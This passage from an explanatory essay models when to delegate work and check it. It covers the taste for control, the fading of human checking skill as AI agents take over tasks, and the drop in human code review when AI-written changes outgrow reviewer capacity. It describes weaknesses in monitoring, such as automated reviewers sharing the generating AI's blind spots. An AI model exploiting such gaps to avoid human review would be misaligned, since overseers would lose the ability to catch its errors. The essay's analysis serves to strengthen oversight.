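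The working-paper version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), gives a lower figure of 59.9%, compared with 50% for people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money. It attributes about two-thirds of that difference to overconfidence and one-third to the taste for control. The most common control premium was zero, though more than a quarter of participants had a positive one and some preferred to give up control. A separate group chose while looking at the questions and never wrote down probabilities. They bet on themselves more often, which suggests that estimating p and q explicitly may reduce this bias.

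The analyst gets 65 points from writing the brief herself. If she would give up a tenth of that to keep control, she will write it herself unless delegating is worth at least 71.5. The delegate's p must then be at least 0.57, instead of 0.39, before she will delegate and check. If it is 0.55, she keeps the work and loses almost 6 points per brief.

Checking may be enough to satisfy this taste. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* links it to a finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) that people won't use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can slightly change the results. If a check makes the analyst feel fully in control, she has no reason to demand a higher p before delegating with monitoring, but she will keep checking until p reaches 0.98, even though the check stops being worth its price at 0.875. The same taste might explain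 some of the checking at the highest trust rating in Chiatti and colleagues' study.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the taste for control without relying on people's stated beliefs. A principal could run a project herself or delegate it to an agent. Whoever ran it chose one of two versions and how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate. Her answer identified two gambles she should value equally: keeping the project, and delegating it at that effort.

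Later, the experimenters asked the principals to value these gambles as ordinary lotteries, without mentioning the project. On average, the principals valued the delegation gamble 16.7% more than the control gamble. They had therefore required better prospects to delegate than to keep control.

This premium grew with the stakes. When the stakes are 1,000, writing the brief herself is worth 920 points to the analyst, so if she demanded 16.7% more from delegating, she would want at least 1,074. Even a perfect delegate is worth only 995, so she would never hand the brief over unchecked. The premium was also larger when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, so fear of the agent's motives is unlikely to explain it.

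Whether this is a mistake depends on who bears the loss. Owens and colleagues note that a loss from overconfidence clearly makes someone worse off, but a loss from a preference for control may not, because the person gets something they value in return. An employer has less reason to pay for an employee's enjoyment of being in charge. The work may also suffer if the delegate resents being controlled, as some participants in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment did.

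### Does the ability to check fade?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: as a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and becomes less able to step in when it fails.

The probability of detecting a failure, d, can fall in two ways as the delegator relies more on the delegate. During a working session, people who approve one routine request after another may stop paying attention, which automation researchers call complacency. Over months or years, people who no longer do the work may lose the skill to judge it.

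Suppose the analyst's delegate has a p of 0.8. Checking his briefs gains her 4.8 points each while she detects 80% of the faulty ones. If years away from the filings reduce d to 40%, each check leaves her 1.6 points worse off. She is then right to stop checking, but she gets 75 points per brief instead of 79.8, and she gets even less practice. Her own writing may also get worse. If q falls from 0.95 to 0.85, writing a brief herself is worth 55 points, which makes delegating look better although the delegate hasn't improved.

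Each of these choices may be the best available at the time, so comparing today's options won't prevent the decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. At first, each brief the analyst writes herself is worth 14.8 points less than one she delegates and checks. If practice keeps d at 80%, she could write almost a third of the briefs herself and still do better than if she delegated them all without checking.

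Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how fast the skill fades or how much practice would preserve it. Theirs is a position paper, and much of the research it draws on concerns other settings, such as older forms of automation or essay writing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, however, one interviewee who used AI for programming felt that their own coding was "getting rusty" from generating everything with it.

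The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that supervising an agent's actions across a long plan is harder than judging a page of search results, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people got better at checking between rounds of a single session, which is some evidence for the objection. But they had just seen which of their solutions had failed, whereas delegators often don't find out about the errors they miss.

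It is hard to tell from someone's behaviour whether their ability is fading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers who spend less time on each decision while approving just as often, but a good reviewer should also spend less time as the delegate becomes more reliable. They also suggest planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, but a reviewer may miss one because she has sensibly chosen to put less effort into checking. By the logarithmic rule, a good delegate's work deserves less effort, so the analyst should expect to miss a larger share of its errors. A better test of her ability is how many errors she finds in a fixed amount of time.

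### When output outgrows review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached its target in April 2026, when the average engineer merged about 2.3 times as many changes as in early 2025. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

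| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes tripled, roughly nine times as many went without human review as before. Reviewers also commented on about two-thirds more changes, though these were a smaller share of the total. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved most of the additional changes without comment.

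Some reduction was unavoidable with twice as many changes per reviewer. When checking time is limited, people should use it where it gains most and let the rest through. He et al. found that the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The records also don't show whether people focused on the changes with the most at stake, because an approval without comment may follow careful reading or none at all.

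The company's target made this hard to see because it counted merged changes, not how well they were reviewed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding volume applies here. The company also relied increasingly on automated reviewers, and if these share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, 84% coverage protects it less than it appears to. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human approval.

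*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

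For contributors who run fleets of agents, the share of their changes that people reviewed fell below 30%. But it was only about half in early 2024, before agents were in use, so about 30 points of the 50-point gap between this group and other contributors already existed then.
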